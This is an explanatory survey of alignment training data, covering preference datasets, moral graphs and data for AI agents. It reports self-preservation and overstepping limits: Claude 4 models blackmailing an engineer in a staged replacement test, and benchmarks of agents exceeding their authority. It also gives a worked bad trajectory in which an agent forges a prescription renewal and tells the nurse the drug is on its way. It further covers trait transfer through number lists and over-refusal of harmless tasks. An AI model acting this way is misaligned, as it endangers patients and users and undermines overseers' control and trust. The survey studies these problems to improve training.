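Suppose the hospital wants votes on answers to the painkiller question. It could recruit fifty of its own nurses, or fifty people from an online work platform, most of whom would answer as patients. It could tell them to favour exact figures, or let them decide for themselves what makes an answer good. Low pay would encourage quick clicking, and instructions in English would exclude patients who don't read it. If the hospital then merges the votes by fitting a reward model to them, it will rank the answers by Borda count, whether or not anyone intended that rule.

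Yeh and colleagues cite evidence that the wording of the instructions and the order of the options can influence annotators more when the topic is subjective.

Nobody asked the people whose writing is in a pretraining corpus to judge anything. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes their participation as involuntary or co-opted, and warns that unequal representation can flatten cultural differences and reinforce stereotypes about minorities. If someone has posted ten thousand comments about medicines, each one affects the next-token loss, but a retired pharmacist who never writes online has no effect on it. Paid annotators at least know that they are giving an opinion, but they often work to the developer's definition of a good answer and don't usually share in the profits.

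### PRISM

PRISM was an early attempt to record who made the judgements. Between November and December 2023, Kirk's team recruited 1,500 English-speaking people, born in 75 countries, through the platform Prolific. The team matched two groups roughly to the UK and US censuses and ran 33 smaller studies elsewhere. Participants earned £9 an hour and took 70 minutes on average, for a total of about £16,000 before fees.

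Each participant first filled in a survey about their background and values, and wrote instructions for an ideal AI model. They then held six conversations: two on any topic, two about something important to them and two about something controversial. Up to four models from a pool of 21 answered each opening message. The participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", with no definition of a good answer in the rating instructions. The 68,371 ratings show how strong each preference was, and each is linked to a profile of the person who gave it.

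Most participants agreed that answers should be factual, fluent and helpful. They disagreed about whether it was important for a model to be aligned with values at all, and their ratings of its importance averaged 54 out of 100 and varied widely. Some groups of participants asked almost the same question, such as the seven religious and seven non-religious participants who asked whether God exists, and people in these groups still preferred different answers.

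The team then simulated small groups choosing a model for everybody. Groups of 10 were more likely than groups of 100 to choose a model that the wider population rated poorly. When 100 white Americans chose, the average rating across the US sample was, if anything, higher than when a representative group of 100 chose, but non-white participants were worse off, which a developer who checked only the average would have missed. No model was the first choice of more than 45% of the US participants who saw it among the opening answers, so whichever model was chosen, most people would have preferred another.

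Model rankings also depended on where the judges came from. Google's PaLM 2 fell four places when the team counted only US participants, and a small Mistral model rose seven places among participants in Africa. Some of this variation may be due to chance, because even random samples of 100 people disagreed considerably about the top ten. Small or one-sided panels remain a problem, although these models are long obsolete.

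### Community Alignment

Recruiting a varied panel does little good if the answers they choose from are all alike. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) measured this problem at Meta before collecting Community Alignment, the dataset described earlier with four deliberately varied answers per prompt.

Researchers surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as a request for travel tips, and chose between four answers to each. The researchers had selected three of the answers to represent the two ends and the middle of a known difference in values, and the fourth was a Llama model's default answer. The analysis used two differences found in the World Values Survey. One contrasts religion and tradition with reason and social change,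 and the other contrasts economic and physical security with individual autonomy.

People within every country varied widely on both measures. When 21 language models answered the same requests in English, almost all of them leaned towards reason and autonomy, and only 41% of participants' scores fell within the models' range.

This figure probably overstates the gap. The main analysis leaves out cases where a participant chose the default Llama answer, which could make people look less like the models than they are. Each person's score on each dimension is also based on only a handful of requests, while each model's score covers all of them, so chance would make people's scores vary more. But the direction of the finding is clear. When a model produced four answers independently, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time.

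The researchers got more varied answers by asking one model to write four at once that "represent diverse values", which raised the share of sets with a traditional answer to 60%. They then tested whether this variety affects what another model can learn. For each PRISM prompt, a GPT-4o judge picked the answer closest to a chosen value, such as tradition. Fine-tuning Llama models on the judge's choices between independently written answers barely changed the models, even when the answers came from 21 different models. When the choices were between the varied answers, the fine-tuned models expressed the chosen value more strongly than the originals in about 70% to 90% of comparisons. The same judge labelled the data and scored the results, so the percentages depend on how it classifies values such as tradition, but this was true of every dataset in the comparison.

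Meta paid Community Alignment's annotators $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education. They went through training and attention checks. The table compares the dataset with PRISM and with Bai and colleagues' helpful-and-harmless data.

| | Helpful and harmless | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
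| Votes linked to an individual | No | Yes | Yes |
| Median conversations per annotator | Unknown | 6 | 26 |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts |
| Written reasons | None | For whole conversations | For 44% of comparisons |

When at least ten people judge the same prompt, a developer can see disagreement directly instead of inferring it from similar prompts. Zhang and colleagues published each vote individually, so developers can decide whether to average the votes, personalise a model or train it to reflect the spread of opinion.

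It is less obvious which facts about the judges are worth recording. Both projects recorded demographics, but in Sorensen (2025), *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, grouping people by their inferred values predicted their judgements far better than sorting them into the same number of demographic groups. Sorensen infers these values from a person's past judgements and summarises them in a short description that retains over 70% of the useful information in those judgements. For the hospital, a note that a nurse values speed over explanation might be more useful than the nurse's age.

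### Public input on a specification

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) used public judgements to revise the company's Model Spec, not to train a model directly. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. They had to read English but could explain their choices in their own language. They also scored grading criteria and wrote some of their own.

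OpenAI also had a model rank the same answers by applying the Spec. On average, participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure could mean that everyone agreed on four-fifths of the questions, or that most people agreed on nearly all of them while a minority often objected. The ranking model was also trained partly on human preferences, so it may have interpreted vague passages of the Spec in line with popular opinion.

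Researchers and a reasoning model then turned the disagreements into proposed changes. The researchers sometimes caught things the model missed, such as the importance participants gave to indirect signs of suicidal intent. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some proposals, deferred others, and rejected the rest on principle or because they were impractical. Proposals to change rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy were less likely to be adopted. The team didn't ask participants whether the final proposals expressed what they had meant.

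OpenAI therefore consulted the public but made the decisions itself. One reason for this is that participants judged each prompt separately and didn't have to consider, for example, whether a permissive rule on political content would help someone run a mass persuasion campaign. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is still investing in ways to gather public input.

### Rules for merging disagreement

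A public process can also use a threshold of support to decide which statements to keep. In *Chain of Alignment* (2024), a representative sample of Americans discussed how a chatbot should handle subjects such as mental health, and submitted more than 1,000 statements about good outcomes, bad outcomes and limits. The researchers kept those with support above about 50%, and a language model combined them into a set of objectives. A threshold is easy to explain, but it removes statements that only a minority supports, even if that minority is the group most affected.

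Popular statements can also be too vague to train on. Collective constitutional AI, an Anthropic project from 2023, let people submit principles and vote on each other's, then favoured those with support across different groups. The resulting principles included "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should always do the right thing".

Merging people's moral judgements can reverse a preference they all share. *Accounting for Context* (2026) proves that a broad class of merging methods violates the weak Pareto principle, under which a group should prefer one option to another if everyone in it does. The paper relates this result to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined.

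Suppose nurses and patients rate two styles of answer, one that cites the leaflet and one that doesn't, and that nurses are generally more lenient:

| | Cites the leaflet | Doesn't cite it |
|---|---|---|
| Approved by nurses | 9 of 10 (90%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| Approved by patients | 30 of 100 (30%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Approved overall | 39 of 110 (35%) | 82 of 110 (75%) |

Both groups rate the answers that cite the leaflet higher, but the other answers score higher overall because the lenient nurses happened to rate most of them. A developer could avoid this by recording which group gave each rating and comparing the two styles of answer within each group.

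A rule for merging people's judgements also can't correct a poor account of what each person thinks. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) studied how people would allocate donated kidneys and found that their reasoning varied in ways the usual models of individual preference don't capture. Talking to participants revealed aspects of their reasoning that surveys often miss.

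### Moral graphs

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, build their data from such conversations. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define values as criteria that people use to make choices and that are "not merely instrumental". Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend might check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate talk. Only the second criterion is a value, because it reflects what the person cares about.

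The method, moral graph elicitation, has four steps:

1. A participant picks a difficult request. In the trial, one was from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent whose son wouldn't do his homework, and one from someone asking what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used.
2. A GPT-4 chatbot asks what the participant would pay attention to in responding. If the participant offers a slogan, the chatbot asks about choices they have made themselves, or about someone they admire.
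3. The chatbot writes a "values card" with a title, a summary and a list of things to attend to. The participant edits it until it is right.
4. GPT-4 writes stories in which someone moves from one participant's value to another's. Each participant reads three and says whether the person in the story became wiser.

A new value counts as "wiser" here only if it clarifies what was important about the old one or balances it with other concerns, so that the person no longer needs the old one in that context.

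A record in the finished graph holds a context and two values cards, with an arrow from the less wise card to the wiser one. The researchers draw an arrow if most people who judged the move from one card to the other agreed with it. For the painkiller question, the context might be "when someone in pain asks for a dose", with an arrow from "give people the facts they ask for" to "help people see which facts apply to them".

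To find the best value for each context, the team used PageRank, the method that Google originally developed to rank web pages. Each of the $N$ values gets a score

$$s(v) = \frac{1-d}{N} + d \sum_{u \to v} \frac{s(u)}{k(u)},$$

where $u$ runs over the values with an arrow to $v$, $k(u)$ is the number of arrows leaving $u$, and $d$ is usually 0.85. A value with no arrows leaving it shares its score equally among all the values. Suppose three values each have an arrow to A, and A has an arrow to D. A has three arrows coming in and D has only one, so A would win a simple count. But PageRank gives D 0.38, A 0.34 and the others 0.09 each, because D inherits the support for A.

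### What the trial found

The team tried the method on 500 Americans, representative in age, sex and political affiliation. Participants took about 15 minutes, and their answers produced 85 distinct values and 100 arrows. Of the participants, 97% arrived at a values card and 89% felt well represented by the process. After seeing their own value next to one that others had judged wiser and one they had judged less wise, 89% thought its position was fair. Participants also rated the process higher than comparable groups rated a version of collective constitutional AI.

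One result suggests that the graph can find expertise that a vote would miss. In 60 conversations, participants said they had had or considered an abortion. The value these women expressed most often, "Informed Autonomy", rose to the top of the PageRank scores as more people took part, but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes. Nobody had to decide beforehand who the experts were. However, this is one value on one topic, and it appeared in only about 13 of the 60 conversations (22%).

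The main weakness is that GPT-4 wrote the stories. The researchers prompted it to make each move look like a gain in wisdom, so participants may have been agreeing with a persuasive story. They acknowledge this and suggest using real people's accounts instead. Another check would be whether some participants, shown the same move in reverse, approve of that too.

The graph is also based on little data. The 500 people judged three stories each, making about 1,500 judgements, or at most 15 per arrow on average. With little more than one arrow per value, a few votes could change the winner. The lack of conflict is less surprising in a graph this sparse. The team also left out values it couldn't reconcile, about 4% of the time, and ignored the arrows in one small cycle.

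Klingefjord and colleagues note that the 500 Americans don't represent other countries. People who endorse a graph also haven't endorsed the behaviour of a model trained on it, and the team had not yet evaluated such a model. The wisest value for a person giving advice might be wrong for an AI, for instance in therapy. The researchers have no solution for questions that are really about who holds power, and suggest voting or separate models for those.

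Regardless of these results, the method has an advantage over a vote because someone can read a card and disagree with it. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) cites the method as an example of building reflection into how a developer collects values. It adds that the method doesn't assume every preference has a value behind it, which matters when people simply like bulleted lists.

### How post-training narrows the range

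Even if the data records a wide range of judgements, a model may lose the ability to express them during post-training. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) tested for this by showing models several of one person's judgements and asking them to predict the next. They call the ability to override default predictions and adapt to such examples in-context steerability.

They compared Gemma, Qwen and Llama base models of 8 to 14 billion parameters with the developers' post-trained versions. Post-training significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. Two of those 7 involved predicting which chatbot reply someone would prefer, which is close to what post-training teaches. On ordinary tests of ability, which have one right answer, post-training raised accuracy in 8 of 24 cases and lowered it in 2. Post-training therefore seems to damage something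 more specific than the general ability to learn from examples.

Post-training does its damage mostly by making the models overconfident in their predictions. In predicting a person's answers to the World Values Survey, the base version of Gemma was right 42.1% of the time and the post-trained version 40.4%. But the average loss rose from 1.50 to 4.10, which means that the typical (geometric mean) probability the model gave to the person's actual answer fell from 22% to under 2%.

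To repair this, Sorensen's team compiled more than 40 data sources into over 90 tasks. Many are records of individual people's opinions or tastes, and others are collections with many valid answers, such as poems or random numbers. A training example has a description $z$, followed by inputs $x_j$ and outputs $y_j$ that all come from the same person or process, in random order. The model starts from the base version and learns to lower

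$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_j \mid z, x_1, y_1, \dots, x_{j-1}, y_{j-1}, x_j).$$

The model must predict the first output from only the description and the first input, so it does best by spreading its probability over every output that might fit. It can narrow its prediction with each further output it sees. If an example contains ten votes from one nurse, the model learns to keep its prediction for the first vote broad and to predict the tenth from the previous nine. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same votes would pool the votes of all the nurses.

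On tasks from sources it had not trained on, the model trained with Spectrum Tuning had a lower loss than the base model in 14 of 15 multiple-choice comparisons. Its accuracy was the same in 10, better in 3 and worse in 2. So Spectrum Tuning mainly preserves an ability that base models already have and improves their calibration. It is still useful, since Sorensen's dissertation reports that base models follow instructions poorly, which makes them less usable, and that the method improves this too. The experiments don't show whether much larger commercial models lose as much of the ability.

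These results fit with what Zhang and colleagues found. A model that almost never gives a traditional answer by default will often write one when asked for a variety of views, so it still has the range of views it learned in pretraining. Only its default answers narrow, and those are the ones most users see.

### Models as judges

Developers can also have a model make the judgements. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2022, people write a short list of principles. A model then reads one of the principles and two responses to a prompt, and picks the response that fits the principle better. Its choice becomes a preference comparison for training, just as a contractor's choice would.

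Using a model to judge pairs can cost much less than paying people. If each of Community Alignment's 233,319 comparisons took two minutes, the annotators' pay would have been between about $220,000 and $700,000. A developer who changes a principle can also use the model to relabel the whole dataset without hiring anyone. Yeh and colleagues cite a study in which feedback from weak language models matched or outperformed fully human-annotated data.

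A few people's principles then have far more influence than any contractor's vote, and the model determines how they apply. One principle used with Claude was to choose the response that "least gives the impression of medical authority or expertise". This might suit a patient at home, but for the ward nurse it would favour a vague reply over the correct figure. As Klingefjord and colleagues point out, the constitution doesn't specify which principle takes priority in a given context.

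A model's judgements also reflect its own training. If the judge leans towards secular answers, so will the comparisons, and a developer who tests the newly trained model with the same judge may not notice. Yeh and colleagues list bias and inconsistency among the main problems with model feedback, and call for standard ways to verify it.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Reading a sample of the data would reveal many such problems, but possibly not all. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported "subliminal learning", in which a model picks up another model's trait from data unrelated to that trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment and repeats it with small open models.

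Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything other than numbers and separators. They fine-tune a "student" model on 10,000 of the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats, and ask it to name its favourite animal. The student becomes more likely to say "cat".

Nief and colleagues argue that this is a fragile side effect of one training method. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, saves computing power by leaving a model's original weights $W_0$ fixed and training only a small addition:

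$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA.$$

Here $B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows, so the rank $r$ limits how complex the change can be, and $\alpha$ sets its size. For several animals, the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and weak at very low or high ones. It disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. Some animals, such as dolphins, never transferred, and Llama 3.1 didn't show the effect.

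The effect also depended on the system prompt. Before training, Qwen2.5 named the wolf 8.9% of the time. After training on a wolf-lover's numbers at rank 32, it did so 50.4% of the time under the system prompt used in training, but only 12.9% without one. Switching off the trained addition at the word "Qwen" in the prompt removed most of the effect for the animals tested that way.

This makes it less likely that hidden traits are spreading through every model-written dataset. But Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. OpenAI doesn't publish how that service works, so outsiders can't tell whether the LoRA explanation applies to those models.

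Even if the effect is rare, it is a problem for anyone who checks data by reading it, because the researchers had already removed everything a reader might object to and the numbers still carried the preference. Nief and colleagues also found that the strength of the effect depended much more on the random seed used to generate the numbers than on the one used in training, so two batches from the same teacher could look equally harmless but have effects of different strengths.

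The hospital should still read its data, since a person can spot a wrong dose or a missing prescription check. It should also record which model wrote each example and under what instructions, and test the trained agent for traits that are never mentioned in the data. Some of those tests need to use the system prompt from training, because the wolf preference would have been easy to miss without it.

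This matters because developers often generate alignment data as the experiment did, by giving a model a temporary instruction and deleting that instruction before training. Nief and colleagues tested only simple tastes, such as favourite animals, and it is unclear how often a more serious trait would transfer by accident.

### Paying people to write moral reasoning

*Pay people to create high quality alignment training data* (testingthewaters, November 2026), a short post on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI companies should rely less on models to write this data. These companies have plenty of money and already pay professionals to produce examples of tasks such as using PowerPoint. The post proposes paying scholars and moral thinkers from different traditions to write out in detail how they would approach hard cases. It also suggests recording long conversations in which people with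 different ethical views play the assistant, since this is quicker than writing essays.

The post's main criticism of model-written documents is that they are less diverse and have a recognisable style. The narrow range of the 21 models' answers supports the point about diversity. Asking for diverse values helped, but 40% of the resulting sets still contained no traditional answer. Human experts could also contribute reasoning that no model would produce unprompted, much as physicians did for HealthBench's criteria. However, the post reports no experiment, and human data has its own problems, as the audits of crowdworkers' votes showed. The company would still have to choose the thinkers.

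The cost depends on how much data is needed. The post suggests 2 gigabytes or more, which is roughly 330 million words. Having people write that much at 500 words an hour and $90 an hour, the top rate for Community Alignment, would cost about $60 million. But the advice conversations that nearly eliminated misconduct in Claude Sonnet 4's tests totaled only 3 million tokens. At the same rates, people could write that much for about $400,000, which a leading AI company could easily afford.

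The best argument for model-written data is that it has worked in experiments. Claude wrote and revised those advice conversations. A model can check responses against a constitution thousands of times and produce the billions of tokens that changes to pretraining may require. Getting hundreds of philosophers to follow one specification consistently is much harder, although consistency is a drawback if the aim is to record how people disagree.

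Developers can also combine the two. In Community Alignment, a model wrote varied answers and people chose between them. The post's proposal to keep some of the human-written cases for testing seems worth adopting even for a company that trains only on model-written data, because scholars who wrote their cases independently are less likely to share the quirks of the model that wrote the training data.

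## What data for agents has to add

A philosopher normally describes a hard case before writing out how to handle it, but an agent rarely gets such a description. For example, a nurse might type "Can you get his evening painkiller up here?" If the order would be wrong, the reason is in a chart the agent hasn't opened yet.

Acting differs from answering in other ways. An agent may face a dilemma after it has already done part of a task. Its actions take effect before anyone reads what it wrote, whereas a patient can still decide not to follow a chatbot's bad answer. Its actions may also affect people who never prompted the model, such as the patient who swallows the tablet or the doctor whose name is on the prescription.

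Good behaviour in chat doesn't reliably carry over to these conditions. *AgentAlign* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, two small commercial models of the time, refused about 90% or more of harmful text-only requests but less than 20% of harmful tasks that they could carry out with tools. The text requests and the tool tasks came from two benchmarks that differ in more than the tools, so the tools may not explain the whole gap.

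### Why chat data was not enough for Claude 4

Anthropic had three possible explanations for why Claude 4 models blackmailed an engineer in its staged test. Safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, or training for other skills might have generalised badly. Safety training might also have left a gap, so that the models behaved as pretraining had taught them to expect an AI to behave.

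Kutasov and colleagues now favour the last explanation. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training was chat without tool use. They think a model given an email account and threatened with replacement treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story, and behaved as an AI in such a story would.

Their evidence includes the earlier results that better fine-tuning data and synthetic documents each reduced misconduct. Reinforcement learning also improved behaviour, even in a model that had received neither. They reason that if the existing training had caused the problem, more of it should have made behaviour worse. This last step is weak, because the reinforcement learning run included none of the coding and problem-solving environments that would be the cause under the second explanation.

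The researchers also tested whether adding tools to the safety data would help. In their standard environments, the user's message contained a harmful request or a jailbreak, with a short system prompt or none. They left the user's message unchanged, added tool definitions, and wrote longer, more varied system prompts, some of which tried to describe circumstances where helping would be acceptable. The tools were of no use for the request, and a person was always present in the conversation. Models trained on a mix that included these modified environments improved faster on the blackmail and sabotage tests than models trained only on the standard ones. The researchers call this gain small but significant in their detailed account, but they call the reduction in misconduct substantial in the study's summary.

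It is surprising that unused tools would help. A plausible reason is that a model trained only on plain chat learns to associate good conduct with the chat format, much as the models trained by Dubiński and colleagues associated bad conduct with Python formatting. The experiment changed the tools and the system prompts together, so it's unclear which of them mattered. Chat data can also help agents, since the advice conversations described earlier nearly eliminated the same misconduct without any tool use.

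### What an agent record must contain

Data for agents has to include whole tasks, along with what the agent was allowed to do in them, because unused tools don't show a model what a good action looks like.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, provide a compact format for this, which they call an authorization contract:

$$\mathcal{A} = (I, \mathcal{C}, \mathcal{O}).$$

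Here $I$ is the user's instruction, $\mathcal{C}$ is a list of criteria for completing the task, and $\mathcal{O}$ is a list of actions outside the agent's authority. A run completes the task if it meets at least one criterion in $\mathcal{C}$, and exceeds the agent's authority if it includes at least one action in $\mathcal{O}$. A judge decides the two questions separately. In one case, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and lets it consult a forum. The agent posts the user's code on the forum and then reports the correct fix, so it has both completed the task and exceeded its authority.

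The researchers designed this format for testing. A training record also has to show the agent why an action is off limits and what to do instead. For the nurse's request, it might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Have the patient's evening painkiller delivered to the ward |
| What is authorised, and by whom | The hospital lets the agent read this patient's chart and order against a valid prescription. Only a prescriber may write, change or renew one |
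| Tools | Read chart, read prescription, edit prescription, place order, cancel order, message staff |
| Reversibility | The agent can cancel an order until it leaves the pharmacy. Nobody can take back a dose the patient has swallowed |
| Others affected | The patient, and the doctor who signed the prescription |
| When to ask | The prescription has expired or conflicts with the chart |
| When to stop | No prescriber answers |
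| What to report | Any step that is late, missing or uncertain |

The tools include one that the agent has no authority to use. This is common in practice, because software often gives an agent the same login as a member of staff. In this case, the prescription expired at six o'clock, and two agents deal with it differently:

| Step | Good trajectory | Bad trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens the prescription and sees that it has expired | Opens the prescription and sees that it has expired |
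| 2 | Opens the chart and finds a worrying kidney test from the afternoon | Extends the prescription by a day |
| 3 | Sends the doctor on call the drug, the last dose and the test result | Places the order |
| 4 | Tells the nurse that the order is waiting for the doctor, and why | Tells the nurse that the painkiller is on its way |
| 5 | Orders the dose on the new prescription once the doctor has signed it | |

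These criteria separate them:

- The agent places no order without a prescription that is valid at that moment.
- The agent leaves the prescription itself alone.
- The doctor receives the facts needed for the decision, and no other private information about the patient.
- The nurse learns of the delay straight away.
- After the doctor signs, the agent completes the order without further questions.

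The first two criteria should be requirements, so that points for a prompt delivery and a polite message can't make up for a forged renewal. Outcomes are a poor substitute for these criteria. If the doctor would have renewed the prescription anyway, the patient gets the same tablet in both trajectories, and gets it sooner in the bad one. If the doctor let the prescription lapse because of the kidney test, the forged renewal could injure the patient.

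The dataset also needs the same request with a valid prescription, where the agent should place the order. Otherwise the agent may learn to message a doctor every time, as Google DeepMind's model learned to ask for clarification of "What is 1+1?".

Data for agents has to specify what information an agent may access, separately from what actions it may take. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) distinguishes action overreach, such as phoning an airport when the task didn't call for it, from data overreach, such as reading someone's bank activity to help with a travel budget. Both can look helpful. An agent that reads the charts of everyone on a ward to find out which doctor answers fastest would be committing data overreach, even if it never placed a wrong order.

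### How often agents exceed their authority

Zhang, Li and colleagues used their contracts to build a benchmark of 286 tasks, starting from 44 documented cases of agents going beyond their instructions. They ran GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 on every task, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools). The agent could always complete the task within its authority, but nothing blocked the forbidden action.

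Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the combinations of model, effort and harness. Some of the comparisons bear directly on what training data should contain:

| Condition | Runs that exceeded authority |
|---|---|
| Low reasoning effort | 19.3% |
| High reasoning effort | 19.1% |
| The forbidden action causes direct harm | 17.9% |
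| The forbidden action causes no direct harm | 20.8% |
| The pressure comes from a malicious instruction | 17.6% |
| The pressure is an ordinary part of the task | 23.5% |

The first two differences are small enough to be due to chance, but the last is statistically significant. More reasoning didn't help overall, which suggests that the agents weren't simply careless. If agents go wrong more often under ordinary pressures than under attack, a dataset made only of attacks leaves out much of the problem.

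The benchmark counts only forbidden actions that the researchers listed in advance, so the true rate of overreach in these runs could be higher. It could also be lower, because the agents had to infer their limits from ordinary language, and people might disagree about some of those limits. Two annotators approved nearly all of the tasks they checked, but they checked only 35. The tasks were also short, with a five-minute deadline.

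*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) found much higher rates of exceeding authority, between 43% and 61% for the most capable models. Each of its 648 test cases includes an attractive unauthorised shortcut, which may explain part of the difference. More capable models exceeded their authority more often, whereas the first benchmark, which covered only four models, found no correlation between completing tasks and exceeding authority.

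On 86% of the drift benchmark's tasks, at least one run succeeded without overreach. A developer could therefore collect many good trajectories from the models' own runs instead of paying people to write them.

### Data that teaches agents to refuse

AgentAlign is one of the better documented training datasets for agents. It has 18,749 examples, of which 4,010 came from existing collections of tool use. To make the rest, the researchers defined 42 general capabilities, such as searching the web or managing files. A language model combined these into sequences of one to five steps that could serve a harmful purpose, and 240 sequences remained after manual review.

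Each sequence then produced many requests, because the simulated environment offered several tools for each capability. With three tools for each of four steps, one sequence gives 81 combinations. The researchers generated harmful requests from these combinations, and harmless ones from the same sequences. Someone could search for addresses, write a message and send it in bulk to run a fraud or to invite people to a reunion. A model trained on both kinds of request can't rely on the tools to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the refusals, and Mistral Large carried out the harmless tasks to produce the trajectories.

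The team fine-tuned three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and tested them on AgentHarm, which pairs 176 harmful tasks with 176 harmless ones:

| | Refuses harmful tasks | Refuses harmless tasks | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral, before | 0.0% | 0.0% | 69.1% |
| Ministral, after | 79.5% | 2.8% | 63.3% |
| Qwen2.5, before | 21.6% | 0.0% | 53.4% |
| Qwen2.5, after | 85.8% | 5.7% | 64.2% |
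| Functionary, before | 52.8% | 0.6% | 45.9% |
| Functionary, after | 88.6% | 12.5% | 53.5% |

Telling the untrained Ministral model to refuse harmful requests raised its refusals only from 0.0% to 0.6%, so the model learned something from the data that it could not get from a prompt. Without harmless examples in the training data, Qwen2.5's score on harmless tasks fell to about 35%. Two of the models improved on harmless tasks, probably because of extra practice with tools rather than better values.

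The dataset's main limitation is how it defines the problem. Zhang, Yin and colleagues describe the agent's decision as a function of the request and the available tools, and the result is either "execute" or "refuse". The nurse's request is harmless, so its label would be "execute", and the dataset has no label for stopping halfway because a prescription has expired. The researchers acknowledge that their data contains no exchanges in which a user adds information or changes the request along the way.

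*Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends this kind of training to malicious text that arrives through tools, such as a web page with hidden instructions. It reports better resistance to both kinds of attack with no loss of ability on harmless requests. Neither project covers agents that take shortcuts without any malicious input from users or tools.

### What may flow to whom

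The good trajectory includes a message to the doctor, and deciding what belongs in it is a separate skill. Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025) trained models in this skill in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*. According to contextual integrity, a theory of privacy, whether sharing information is right depends on the sender, the recipient, the person it concerns, the type of information, and the terms on which it is shared. A patient's kidney result may go from the ward to the doctor on call, but not to the patient's employer.

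GPT-4 generated 729 examples from combinations of a setting, a field such as healthcare or finance, and a principle such as consent. Each contains a task, the information it requires and information that the agent should hold back, mixed together without labels. Lan and colleagues trained on 590 of these with reinforcement learning. If $A$ is the set of required keywords and $D$ the set of restricted ones, the reward is

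$$R = \frac{|A_{\text{present}}|}{|A|} - \frac{|D_{\text{present}}|}{|D|},$$

or −1 if the response is in the wrong format.

Suppose the doctor needs four facts, and the chart also contains two that the doctor has no reason to know tonight. The agent's message scores 1 if it contains exactly the four needed facts and 0 if it contains all six or none, so the agent gains nothing by copying out the whole chart.

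After training, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model included everything required and nothing restricted in 48.4% of the test examples, up from 29.7%. A Mistral model of the same size went from 24.5% to 73.4%. The training also reduced leaks on PrivacyLens, a separate test with human annotations, by up to 40%. These are large gains for so little data, although the Qwen model still got more than half of the examples wrong.

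Keyword matching makes the reward simple to compute, but a message can reveal restricted information without using the keywords. If "psychiatric history" is a restricted phrase, a message saying that the patient "spent last spring on the sixth floor" would pass, even though everyone in the hospital knows that the psychiatric ward is on that floor. GPT-4 also determined what counted as restricted, so the models learned privacy norms from its classifications.

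*Loyal Agents* (2026) addresses a situation that such norms don't cover, where the recipient has opposing interests and probes for information to use against the agent's principal (the person or organisation it acts for). A hospital's purchasing agent might need training for this situation if it negotiates with a drug supplier. The pharmacy agent mostly talks to colleagues, and training it to treat them as opponents could make it withhold the kidney result.

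### Learning when to ask

According to *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), existing training gives agents little guidance on when to ask a question, although acting too early can cause irreversible mistakes. The paper proposes that an agent ask only when it expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty about the user's goal and improve what it does next.

A simple version of this rule shows why a record needs to state reversibility. Let $p$ be the chance that an action isn't what the user wants, $L$ the cost of that mistake and $c$ the cost of a question. The agent should ask when

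$$pL > c.$$

If there is a 5% chance that the nurse wanted a different form of the drug, and a wrong order would take ten minutes to cancel and replace, the expected loss is half a minute, so a question that takes the nurse one minute isn't worth asking. If the patient would swallow the wrong dose before anyone noticed, the loss $L$ would be much larger and the agent should ask.

A model can fail by asking too many questions or too few, so the number of questions is a poor measure of success. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked a question on 85.6% of vague instructions, and made the right decision about whether to ask on 83.95% of all instructions, vague and clear. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) lists several other benchmarks, including one that penalises both needless questions and missed ones. The user also has to be able to answer the question, and *Asking What Matters* (2026) makes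 this part of the reward for agents that write software.

Most of this work treats asking a question as a way to find out what the user wants. With the expired prescription, the problem is authority, and the nurse can't resolve it however clearly the agent asks. The formula doesn't apply either, because the agent must wait for the doctor even if it is 99% sure the doctor will agree. Data for agents therefore needs to record whom to ask as well as when.

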